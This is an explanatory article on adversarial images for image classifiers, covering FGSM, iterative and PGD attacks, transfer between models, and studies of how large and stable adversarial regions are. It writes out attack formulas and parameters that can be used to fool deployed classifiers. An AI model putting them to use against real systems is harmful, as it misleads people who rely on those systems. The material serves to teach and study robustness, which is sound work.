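# The space of adversarial images: how stable adversarial regions are and why some attack directions transfer

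## What is an adversarial image, and how do single-step and iterative attacks make one?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers (the weights) that a training procedure sets using labelled examples. An adversarial image is a picture to which someone has deliberately made small changes so that a classifier mislabels it while a person still sees what was there before. In the best-known case, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled the original correctly but labelled the altered version a gibbon with high confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

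A perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered picture and the original, and an attack is any procedure for computing one. Many perturbations also work on networks other than the one they were computed for, which is why the geometry of these images matters to people outside the laboratory that trained the model.

### Pictures as points

A computer stores a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels as 268,203 numbers, three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. If we treat those numbers as coordinates, the picture is a point in a space of 268,203 dimensions. A perturbation is a vector from one point to another, and the classifier divides the space into regions, one for each label.

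The network computes a probability $p(y \mid X)$ for every label $y$ given the picture $X$, and its answer is the label with the highest one. The loss measures how badly it does on the true label. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss,

$$J(X, y) = -\log p(y \mid X),$$

which is about 0.1 when the network gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 when it gives 0.01. Training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker does the reverse, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the picture to raise it.

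The attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written $\nabla_X J$. It is a list of 268,203 slopes, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of them in one backward pass. The attacker therefore learns the slope in every direction with little computation, but only at the current image.

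"Slightly" needs a measure. Two are standard, and for a perturbation $\delta$ with entries $\delta_i$ they are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. Changing one pixel value by 8 gives a distance of 8 under both norms, while changing all 268,203 by 8 gives 8 under L-infinity but about 4,143 under L2.

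The perturbation budget ε is the largest perturbation an attacker may use, measured in the stated norm. Goodfellow and colleagues justified a small L-infinity budget by noting that an 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not respond to smaller changes. The panda's budget, 0.007, is one such step on the scale GoogLeNet uses internally. Most experiments allow more. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used budgets up to 16 on the 0–255 scale because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) still uses 16/255 in its benchmark of more than a hundred attacks. Both norms only roughly approximate what a person would notice.

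### The discovery of 2013

People were fooling classifiers on purpose before deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early cases to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. It credits two groups with independently finding gradient-based attacks in 2013. One, led by Battista Biggio, attacked linear models and small neural networks. The other showed the problem in deep image networks and named it.

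Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation $r$, in L2, that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label $l$ to an image $x$ whose pixel values run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

This is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to solve an approximate version that balanced the size of the perturbation against the loss on the wrong label. The method worked on every image they tried, for every network they studied. In one figure, AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet photograph-recognition contest, labels a row of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

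The second, stranger finding was that images altered to fool one network can also fool another trained on different data. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves, and trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network on the second. Images altered so that the first network got every one wrong also fooled the second network 26.2% of the time. They fooled the third only 5.9% of the time, not far above its 2.1% error rate on unaltered test images. But when the same perturbations were enlarged to a fixed size, about 40% larger on average, the third network's error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of equal size produced under 3%. Networks trained on separate data were evidently sensitive to some of the same perturbation directions.

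### One step along the gradient

L-BFGS was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$X^{adv} = X + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true})\big).$$

A single-step attack computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. It then clips the values to the valid range. The method treats the loss as linear near the image, so that a perturbation δ changes it by $\delta \cdot \nabla_X J$. Under this assumption, no other step within the budget raises the loss more.

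Let a classifier compute the score $s = w \cdot x$ with weights $w = (2, -1, 3, -2)$, and answer "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The picture is $x = (0.5,\ 0.6,\ 0.4,\ 0.6)$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it shows a cat:

$$s = 1.0 - 0.6 + 1.2 - 1.2 = 0.4.$$

Take the loss to be $-s$. Its gradient is $(-2, 1, -3, 2)$, with signs $(-, +, -, +)$. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1 the sign step gives $(0.4,\ 0.7,\ 0.3,\ 0.7)$, and the new score is

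$$s = 0.8 - 0.7 + 0.9 - 1.4 = -0.4.$$

The classifier outputs "dog". No other perturbation within the budget could have changed the score more. Each pixel can add at most $0.1 \times |w_i|$ to the change, so the total is at most $0.1 \times (2+1+3+2) = 0.8$. The sign step achieves this total because it reaches the limit for all four pixels. Ten steps of 0.01 would end at the same point, because the gradient of a linear loss is the same everywhere.

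According to *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a perturbation of L-infinity size ε can change a linear model's score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of pixels even when ε stays fixed, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explained why invisible changes can have large effects. The same holds for logistic regression because its loss, although curved, always rises as the score falls. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, its error was 1.6% on clean images and 99% after a sign step of 0.25.

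Under an L2 budget the best step on a flat slope follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε:

$$X^{adv} = X + \varepsilon \, \frac{\nabla_X J(X, y_{true})}{\|\nabla_X J(X, y_{true})\|_2}.$$

In the four-pixel example, the sign step has an L2 length of 0.2. An L2 step of the same length lowers the score by 0.85 instead of 0.8, but it moves the third pixel by 0.14, which exceeds the L-infinity budget. Neither formula is designed to find the smallest perturbation that causes a wrong label, and neither guarantees a wrong label. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that a higher loss only makes a mistake more likely.

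### Many small steps

A neural network's loss is curved, so the slope at the original picture can mislead. Take two pixels and measure their changes, $a$ and $b$, in units of the budget, so that each may run from −1 to 1. Suppose the loss rises by

$$2a + b - 3ab.$$

At the start, the slopes are 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. Both are positive, so the single-step attack increases both by the maximum allowed, to (1, 1), where the rise is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0.

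An iterative attack instead moves in steps of 0.25 and recomputes the slopes, $2 - 3b$ and $1 - 3a$, after each one. The first two steps go in the same direction as before, to (0.5, 0.5). The slope for $b$ is now negative, so the attack starts lowering $b$ and passes through (0.75, 0.25) to (1, 0), where the loss has risen by 2. The slope for $a$ is still positive, but $a$ has reached the edge of the budget and can't increase further. Four more steps lower $b$ to −1. At (1, −1) the loss has risen by 4, the largest increase anywhere in the box.

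The basic iterative method, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced in their physical-world study, is this procedure on a full-sized image:

$$X_0^{adv} = X, \qquad X_{N+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\varepsilon}\big\{ X_N^{adv} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X_N^{adv}, y_{true})) \big\}.$$

Here α is the step size, and the clip moves any pixel value that is more than ε from the original, or outside 0–255, to the nearest allowed value. They set α to 1 and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 20 steps at ε = 16, so a pixel can take two steps in the wrong direction and still reach the edge. Wang and colleagues use ten steps of size ε/10, so a pixel that reverses even once cannot reach the edge. In the two-pixel example, such an attack would end at (1, −0.2), where the loss has risen by 2.4 instead of 4.

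Both attacks so far are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. On ImageNet, whose thousand categories include many breeds of dog, this often yields dull errors such as one sled dog taken for another. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. Kurakin and colleagues' iterative least-likely-class method picks the label the network considers least probable for the clean image, $y_{LL} = \arg\min_y p(y \mid X)$, and walks downhill on the loss for that label:

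$$X_{N+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\varepsilon}\big\{ X_N^{adv} - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X_N^{adv}, y_{LL})) \big\}.$$

The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants a low loss, on the wrong answer. A dog becomes an aeroplane.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) puts the untargeted iterative attack in the language of optimisation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define the attacker's problem as finding the highest loss within a set $S$ of allowed perturbations, and solve it by

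$$X_{t+1} = \Pi_{X+S}\big( X_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X_t, y_{true})) \big),$$

where Π moves a point that has left the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget that is the clipping already described. For an L2 budget it shrinks the perturbation back to length ε. What they added in practice was the starting point, which they drew at random from the allowed set, running the attack again from many such points. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images they examined (CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs), up to 100,000 restarts per image ended at very similar loss values, and they took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Usage is loose, and many authors write PGD for the basic iterative method with no random start.

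Extra steps make an attack much more successful against the model that supplies the gradients. With the budget at 16/255, Wang and colleagues' single-step attack fooled a ResNet-50, a common image network, on 49.2% of images, and a ten-step iterative attack fooled it on 99.6%.

### Attacking a model from outside

All these formulas use the gradient, so the attacker needs the model's weights. An attacker who has them is in the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals. NIST describes black-box attackers who query the model and work from the scores or labels it returns. A transfer attack can work without queries. The attacker computes adversarial images on their own source model and submits them to the target model, hoping they cause errors there too. Recent papers often call the source model the "surrogate" and the target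 model the "victim".

How often it carries over depends on what one divides by. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, report two figures. The transfer rate counts only the adversarial images that fooled the source model, and gives the share of those that also fool the target. The transferred error rate is the share of all attacked images that the target mislabels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two attacks each alter the same 1,000 images, all of which both models label correctly beforehand:

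| | Single-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the source model | 600 | 990 |
| Fool both models | 300 | 446 |
| Fool only the target model | 100 | 4 |
| Transfer rate | 300 / 600 = 50% | 446 / 990 = 45% |
| Transferred error rate | 400 / 1,000 = 40% | 450 / 1,000 = 45% |

The single-step attack has the higher transfer rate but the lower transferred error rate, which explains part of the dispute over which kind of attack transfers better. The transfer rate suits an attacker who can test images on the source model and discard the failures, while the transferred error rate suits one who has to alter every image and accept the results. Wang and colleagues' "attack success rate" divides by all adversarial images, so it is closer to the transferred error rate.

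On real test sets, the target model also gets some clean images wrong. For the least-likely-class attack between two copies of Inception v3, a Google network, Kurakin and colleagues found a transfer rate of 13% and a transferred error rate of 32%. Inception v3 mislabels about 22% of ImageNet's test photographs without any attack, which alone can account for nearly all of the gap between the two rates.

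## Are adversarial images isolated points or do they fill regions?

An attack produces a single image, but much of the attack's practical value depends on whether nearby images also fool the classifier. If the wrong label held only at one exact combination of pixel values, recompressing the file would remove it, and a second network would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

### Rare pockets or broad regions

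Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial images are rare, and described them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a picture would hardly ever hit. To explain how a network could do well on test pictures when nearly all of them had adversarial images close by, they tentatively compared these images to the rational numbers. Fractions lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line, yet a random point is almost certainly not a fraction. Adversarial images might likewise lie close to every picture but almost never be found by chance. They added that they did not really know how often such images occur.

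An adversarial image for these networks cannot be an isolated point, because their layers compute continuous functions. A small enough change to the pixels produces only a small change in the scores. If "ostrich" scores higher than every other label for one picture, it also does so for every picture close enough to it, so an adversarial image is surrounded by a ball of other adversarial images. The ball could still be tiny. Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper bounds on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers can magnify a change, and the product of those bounds is about 790,000. With that worst-case figure, if the top label leads by one point, the guaranteed radius of the ball is less than a millionth of a pixel unit. The real ball may be far larger, but finding its size takes experiments.

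Goodfellow and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2013 paper, rejected the pockets altogether. On their linear account, a perturbation works as long as it points far enough along the gradient, and a great many perturbations do. Take again the four-pixel classifier with weights (2, −1, 3, −2), which gives a cat picture a score of 0.4. With a budget of 0.1 per pixel, every perturbation δ that satisfies

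$$2\delta_1 - \delta_2 + 3\delta_3 - 2\delta_4 < -0.4$$

turns the cat into a dog. These perturbations fill one solid corner of the box of allowed perturbations, without holes, and the corner takes up about 5% of the box. Someone drawing perturbations at random would need about 19 tries to hit it. In a picture with thousands of pixels the share can be so small that random draws practically never succeed, and the corner is still solid. So the failure of random sampling fits broad regions as well as it fits pockets.

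The direct evidence in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" comes from a single line. The experiment moved a handwritten 4 backwards and forwards along its sign-gradient direction and recorded the ten class scores of a maxout network (one built from piecewise linear units) at each step. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and wrong labels held over long unbroken stretches, which rules out tiny, isolated pockets along that line. But the line was chosen because it leads to errors, and far enough along it the image no longer looks like a digit, so part of each stretch contains unrecognizable images rather than adversarial ones.

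Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, initially assumed that the blind spots were small, and tried to move adversarial MNIST images out of them with random noise and blurring. Neither brought the error rate back to its level on clean images, so they concluded that the blind spots were fairly large. Their figures are more mixed. A light blur restored the correct classification of between about 30% and 56% of the adversarial images, depending on the network. For their convolutional network, a heavier blur cut the error on adversarial images from 100% to 43.8%, but raised the error on clean images from 0.9% to 4.0%.

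Another of their experiments fits neither picture neatly. They trained an autoencoder, a network that outputs a corrected version of its input, to turn adversarial images back into the originals. It cut the error from nearly 100% to below 10% on all four classifiers, even when its training images came from a different classifier. A learned correction therefore succeeded where random noise mostly failed, so the way out of these regions seems to lie in particular directions. (The repair was no defence. When Gu and Rigazio attacked the autoencoder and classifier together, they needed even smaller perturbations than before.)

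### Two-dimensional maps

One line says nothing about width. David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow added a second dimension in *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), a book chapter with maps of the labels around a picture. To draw one, take a picture $X$, an adversarial direction $u$ and a direction $v$ perpendicular to it, and classify

$$X + a\,u + b\,v$$

for a grid of values of $a$ and $b$. Each grid point gets a colour for its label. The results look a little like stained glass, hence the usual name, church window plots. *DeepAdversaries* (2021), a study of galaxy classifiers that adapted the method, describes the original layout as having the adversarial direction on the horizontal axis and a perpendicular one on the vertical.

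Goodfellow's 2016 Berkeley lecture, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, showed maps of this kind beside maps of random cross-sections. According to *Lecture 16*, notes on a similar talk, each map had a CIFAR-10 test picture at its centre, with the sign-gradient step pointing right and a random perpendicular direction on the vertical axis. Wrong labels filled the right-hand side. In the random cross-sections, the model gave the correct label almost everywhere.

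A wrong label that fills one side of a map must hold over an area, which rules out a needle-thin pocket. But the maps cover only two of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. Later papers drew more of them. *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018) pairs each adversarial direction with four random perpendicular ones, and *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) shows several slices through the same CIFAR-10 picture. A handful of slices still can't give the volume of a region or the number of independent directions that lead into it. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) takes it as known that adversarial images form a space of at least two dimensions but occupy a negligible fraction of all possible inputs, which is compatible with both early views.

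### Tabacof and Valle's noise probes

In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) tested the regions in many directions at once. They made adversarial images, added random noise to them, and counted how often the classifier still gave the wrong label.

They began with a general statement of the attacker's problem. Let $X$ be a picture with correct label $c$, $D$ the perturbation, $L$ and $U$ the lowest and highest allowed pixel values, and $p = f(X + D)$ the classifier's list of probabilities. The attacker wants to

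$$\text{minimise } \|D\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L \le X + D \le U, \quad \max_i\,(p_i - p_c) > 0.$$

The last condition, which requires some wrong label to score higher than the correct one, makes the problem nonconvex even for a linear classifier. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and finding the nearest point of such a set is comparatively easy. The images that a linear classifier assigns to class $c$ form a convex region with flat boundaries, but the attacker needs the nearest point *outside* that region. The points outside do not form a convex set, because the midpoint between two points beyond opposite boundaries can lie inside the region. A search that heads towards one boundary may therefore stop there even if another is closer.

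For a linear classifier, one can avoid this by solving a separate problem for each wrong label and keeping the smallest perturbation. That means nine problems for MNIST's ten digits and 999 for ImageNet's thousand classes. A deep network's decision boundaries are also curved, which makes even one of these problems hard to solve. Tabacof and Valle instead picked the wrong label $a$ at random and treated the choice as another source of variation.

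They then replaced the condition with a penalty. Tabacof (2017), in *Exploring Adversarial Images in Deep Neural Networks*, his master's dissertation, gives the objective as

$$\text{minimise } \|D\|_2^2 + C \cdot H(p, p^A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L \le X + D \le U,$$

where $p^A$ puts all the probability on $a$, and $H$ is the cross-entropy loss for that label. He also tried penalising the sum of absolute pixel changes, which did not improve the attack. The solver was L-BFGS-B, a version of L-BFGS that keeps every variable between fixed limits. It had 784 pixel values to adjust for MNIST and 146,523 for ImageNet.

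The constant $C$ sets how much weight the attack gives to producing the wrong label relative to keeping the perturbation small. When $C$ is zero, the best perturbation is none, so the attack fails. Tabacof and Valle doubled $C$ from a tiny starting value until the attack succeeded, then used bisection to find the smallest value that still worked. For example, if 8 succeeds and 4 fails, the procedure tries 6, and it keeps halving the gap until it is negligible. Each attempt starts from the last successful perturbation to save time. An image made this way should lie only slightly beyond the decision boundary, which makes it a demanding test of the claim that adversarial images fill broad regions.

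They ran the attack on three classifiers:

- logistic regression on MNIST, with an error rate of about 7.5%;
- a convolutional network on MNIST, with an error rate of 0.8%;
- OverFeat, a pre-trained convolutional network that came fourth in the 2013 ImageNet classification contest.

Each case had 125 adversarial images. The MNIST ones came from 125 different digit images, but the ImageNet ones came from only 25 photographs, five each of abayas, ambulances, bananas, kit foxes and volcanoes. Each photograph was paired with five wrong labels (schooner, bolete, hook, lemur and safe). The ImageNet results are therefore based on fewer independent pictures than the MNIST results.

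To probe a picture, they added an independent random number to every pixel value,

$$x_i' = \mathrm{clamp}(x_i + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \lambda\sigma^2),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the values in that picture's own adversarial perturbation, and the clamp keeps the result within the valid range. The noise level $\lambda$ ran from $2^{-5}$ to $2^5$. Because it multiplies the variance, the typical size of the noise ran from about 0.18 to 5.7 times that of the perturbation. They drew 100 noise patterns for each adversarial image at each level, and did the same for its original. The share of probes that kept the starting label was their measure of stability.

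The adversarial images behaved as if they filled regions rather than being isolated points. Tabacof and Valle needed noise considerably stronger than the adversarial perturbation to move them completely out of their wrong labels, especially on ImageNet. The correctly classified originals were much more stable under the same noise, so the adversarial regions are less stable than those around ordinary images. The need for strong noise does not prove that the boundary is far away, because random noise moves an image very little along any one direction.

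Adversarial images varied widely in how stable their labels were, which averages over 12,500 probes don't show. Some lost their label under the weakest noise, and others kept it at every noise level. On ImageNet, with noise about as large as the perturbation, either nearly all 100 probes kept the starting label or nearly all lost it, for almost every image. The MNIST images were spread more evenly between these extremes.

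Some adversarial images lost their wrong label in nearly every probe, which suggests that a broad half-space, the shape a purely linear account predicts for two classes, is too simple a model for them. If a single flat boundary separated the wrong label from everything else, noise equally likely to push either way would push an image deeper into the wrong side at least as often as out of it, so at least half the probes would keep the wrong label. With such noise, losing the label in nearly every probe requires boundaries on several sides, or one that curves round the image. This argument may not apply to Tabacof and Valle's data, because their noise had the same mean as the perturbation and may have brightened or darkened the whole picture slightly.

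Tabacof and Valle also varied the kind of noise. Adversarial perturbations have heavy tails, meaning that a few pixels change by much more than they would under Gaussian noise of the same variance. Excess kurtosis, which measures this and is zero for a Gaussian, averaged 7.8 for logistic regression, 17.6 for the MNIST network and 6.5 for OverFeat. They also report a mean pixel change of 118.4 out of 255 for OverFeat, which is impossible for a barely visible perturbation, but shifting or rescaling the values would change the mean without affecting the kurtosis. They drew the noise for a second round of probes at random from the perturbation's own pixel values, which preserved the heavy tails but destroyed the spatial pattern.

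On ImageNet, this noise changed the classification of both adversarial and original images more readily than Gaussian noise of about the same variance. On MNIST, the two kinds of noise had similar effects. Heavy tails can't fully explain the difference, since the MNIST network's perturbations had the heaviest tails. Tabacof and Valle suggested studying the perturbation's spatial arrangement next.

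The comparison between shallow and deep classifiers is harder to interpret. Under weak noise, logistic regression returned more adversarial images to their correct class than the convolutional network did, but under strong noise it left more of them with the adversarial label. Tabacof and Valle write in their abstract that the shallow classifier seems more robust, but in their conclusion they claim only that it seems no more susceptible than the deep one. The weaker claim is safer, partly because stability under noise measures how easily an image leaves an adversarial region, not how far an attacker must go to enter it.

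On that second measure, Szegedy and colleagues had found little difference on MNIST. The smallest perturbations that fooled their least regularised linear classifier on every training image averaged 0.062 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers. A much heavier penalty on large weights raised the linear classifier's average to 0.14, but the classifier then got 20% of clean test digits wrong.

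Tabacof and Valle took their result as a sign that linearity might not fully explain adversarial images, since the most linear of their classifiers was no easier to fool. Their doubt is reasonable, but the result is weak evidence against the linear explanation because Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that deep networks are also close to linear. The experiment also can't show that greater depth makes a classifier more vulnerable, because OverFeat, which seemed the most susceptible of the three, had 187 times as many inputs as the MNIST classifiers and a hundred times as many labels.

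### How far past the boundary an attack stops

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, objected that Tabacof and Valle had looked only at a small ball around each image. To look further out, they moved away from an image in a straight line until the predicted label changed, then recorded the distance and the new label. They did this in 1,000 random, mutually perpendicular directions for CIFAR-10, and in 1,568 for MNIST (784 lines, each followed both ways).

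They compared three attacks. The first, which they call OptBrittle, is an optimisation attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, set to stop as soon as the label changes. The second is the fast gradient sign method. The third, OptMargin, is their own, and it looks for a small perturbation that fools the classifier at 20 points simultaneously: the adversarial image itself and 19 copies of it, each shifted by a fixed amount in a different random direction. If $\ell_i$ is a penalty that stays positive while the classifier gives the correct label at point $i$, the attack minimises

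$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\,(\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_{20}).$$

He and colleagues found that a small change in most directions returned an OptBrittle image to its original class. OptMargin and sign-gradient images were farther from the decision boundaries, though still closer than benign images. The regions across the boundaries from an OptBrittle image tended to belong mostly to one class, while those around a benign image were more varied, especially on MNIST.

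Region classification, a defence by Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Gong, illustrates the difference. It classifies 100 random points in a small cube around the picture and returns the most common label. The table gives the average size of the successful perturbations (root mean square, on a 0–1 scale for MNIST and 0–255 for CIFAR-10) and the share of attacked images that this method labelled correctly.

| Attack | MNIST: perturbation | MNIST: correct after vote | CIFAR-10: perturbation | CIFAR-10: correct after vote |
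|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptBrittle | 0.073 | 95% | 0.82 | 71% |
| OptMargin | 0.158 | 1% | 1.13 | 5% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.219 | 16% | 8.00 | 16% |

Without the vote, the classifiers labelled none of the OptBrittle or OptMargin images correctly. On CIFAR-10, the vote labelled 71% of the OptBrittle images correctly, but 5% of the OptMargin images. OptMargin's perturbations were only 37% larger, but the attack took nearby points into account when choosing them. So whether an adversarial image looks isolated depends heavily on where the attack stopped.

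The vote's success against OptBrittle is further evidence that the boundaries are curved. Cao and Gong's noise is symmetric, so it could not favour the original class if there were only one flat boundary. For the correct label to win 95% of the votes, the original class must wrap around most of these images. This is roughly what one would expect from an attack that searches for the nearest image with a wrong label, because the nearest point of a region is often the tip of the part that sticks out furthest.

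In a small ImageNet experiment, He and colleagues found that the vote labelled 64% of OptBrittle images correctly, compared with 66% of clean ones. Tabacof and Valle found their ImageNet images hard to dislodge, but they tested noise only up to 5.7 times as large as the perturbation. The noise in the vote was about 22 times as large as the perturbation, so both results can be true of the same kind of region.

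He and colleagues then trained a small network to tell adversarial from benign pictures using only the boundary distances and neighbouring classes. On the normally trained MNIST model, it wrongly flagged 9.6% of benign pictures and missed 7.2% of OptMargin images, although region classification had failed against nearly all OptMargin images. The detector missed more of the sign-gradient images, 12.8% on MNIST and 32.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it missed 41% and wrongly flagged 39% of benign pictures, which is not much better than guessing, but that test used only 100 pictures and He and colleagues call it preliminary. The surroundings of adversarial and benign images differed most clearly when the attack had stopped close to the boundary, and He and colleagues left open whether a better attack could remove the difference.

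### Do dense regions explain transfer?

Tabacof and Valle also concluded that dense regions help explain why an adversarial image can fool several networks. They reasoned that a second network's boundary lies in a slightly different place, but an image surrounded by adversarial neighbours stays on the wrong side of it. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it, because they ran every probe only on the classifier they had used to compute the image. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued in the reverse direction, from shared mistakes to broad regions, so neither argument can be used to check the other.

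A thick region also does not guarantee that an adversarial image will transfer to a second network. Noise moves the image in a random direction, while changing the network may move the boundary in a specific direction. If the second network's boundary lies slightly farther from the original picture along the perturbation, an image that has only just crossed the first boundary will not reach the second, however well it withstands noise.

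Szegedy and colleagues' transfer figures suggest that this happens. In their split-MNIST experiment, they trained two networks of different sizes on one half of the data and a third network on the other half. The smallest perturbations that fooled the larger of the first two networks fooled the smaller one on only 6.25% of images, but enlarging those perturbations raised the figure to 96%. Against the third network, the same enlargement raised the error rate only from 5.1% to 22%, so going deeper into one network's adversarial region does not guarantee reaching another's.

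## How many independent adversarial directions does an image have?

Tabacof and Valle's noise probes showed that adversarial images have adversarial neighbours, but even a thick adversarial region may be reachable from the original image along only a few directions. The number of directions matters for transfer because two networks that each had only one out of thousands would rarely share it, while two large sets are more likely to overlap. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, was the first paper to try to count these directions.

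Tilting an adversarial direction very slightly gives another adversarial direction, so any count needs a rule for which directions count as separate. Tramèr and colleagues counted only orthogonal directions, which are at right angles to each other. An image with $d$ pixel values can have at most $d$ of these.

### What the gradient allows

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the original image. A small step $\delta$ changes the loss by about $g \cdot \delta$, so for a fixed step size, a direction helps the attacker in proportion to the cosine of its angle with $g$. Suppose a direction needs a cosine of at least $\alpha$ to work. Tramèr and colleagues proved that the largest possible number of orthogonal directions that work is $1/\alpha^2$, rounded down, or the input dimension $d$ if that is smaller.

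The upper limit follows from Pythagoras' theorem. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are orthogonal vectors of length 1, the squares of the gradient's components along them add up to no more than its own squared length:

$$\|g\|^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} (g \cdot r_i)^2 \;\ge\; k\,\alpha^2\,\|g\|^2.$$

Dividing by $\|g\|^2$ gives $k \le 1/\alpha^2$.

The limit can be reached with directions that all make the same angle with the gradient. The sum of any $k$ orthogonal unit vectors has length $\sqrt{k}$ and a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each of them. Rotating the whole set until the sum points along $g$ keeps the vectors orthogonal and gives each a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with the gradient, which is at least α when $k$ is $1/\alpha^2$ rounded down. For $k = 3$, the vectors are like the three edges that meet at the bottom corner of a cube balanced on that corner, with the gradient pointing straight up. The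 edges are at right angles to each other, and each is 54.7° from the vertical.

An attacker who needs the loss to rise by γ, and who may take a step of L2 length ε, needs $\varepsilon\, g \cdot r_i \ge \gamma$. So the right value to put into the lemma is

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon\,\|g\|}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad k = \left\lfloor \left(\frac{\varepsilon\,\|g\|}{\gamma}\right)^2 \right\rfloor$$

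as long as this does not exceed $d$. Tramèr and colleagues print the reciprocal of this α, which would be a cosine above 1 whenever the gradient step has any strength to spare. Their verbal summary also has the count growing with γ and shrinking with ε, when it does the opposite. The slip does not affect the lemma or its proof.

With α = 0.15, the limit is 1/0.0225, or 44 directions. Each is about 81° from the gradient and raises the loss only 15% as fast as the gradient direction does. For all 44 to work, a full step along the gradient must raise the loss nearly seven times as much as the attack requires.

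The same calculation works with distances. If the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance $m$ from the image, a step of length $\varepsilon$ (the budget) crosses it when the cosine between the step and the shortest route is at least $m/\varepsilon$, and the number of independent adversarial directions is $(\varepsilon/m)^2$. A budget of $m$ gives one direction, $2m$ gives four and $5m$ gives 25. Because the number depends on the budget as well as the image, a count reported without its budget is hard to interpret.

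The four-pixel cat with weights (2, −1, 3, −2) and a score of 0.4 is $0.4/\sqrt{18}$, or about 0.094, from the boundary. With an L2 budget of 0.1, the formula gives one direction. Doubling the budget to 0.2 gives four, which is every dimension the picture has. A step of length 0.2 along any of these four directions lowers the score by 0.42, just enough to change the classification from cat to dog.

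### Counts on MNIST

The lemma relies on a linear approximation, so Tramèr and colleagues tested every direction on real networks. For each digit, they computed the gradient on the source model, built the largest orthogonal set for a chosen γ, scaled the vectors to the budget, clipped the pixels to the valid range and counted the errors. They did not know the right γ, so they tried several and kept the one that produced the most errors. They call the method GAAS, for gradient aligned adversarial subspace.

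Perturbations were limited to an L2 norm of 5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Over MNIST's 784 pixels, that is a root-mean-square change of 0.18 per pixel, about three times the smallest perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues needed to fool their networks. The counts below are averages per image.

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal directions that fool the source model | 44.28 | 15.18 |
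| Of these, directions that also fool the target model | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Transfer rate when the method seeks only one direction | 94% | 69% |
| Random points in the spanned space that fool the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random points in the spanned space that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

The usual figure for the dimension of the adversarial subspace that transfers between models is 25, but it comes from one pair of small fully connected networks at one large perturbation budget. For the convolutional pair, the dimension is about two.

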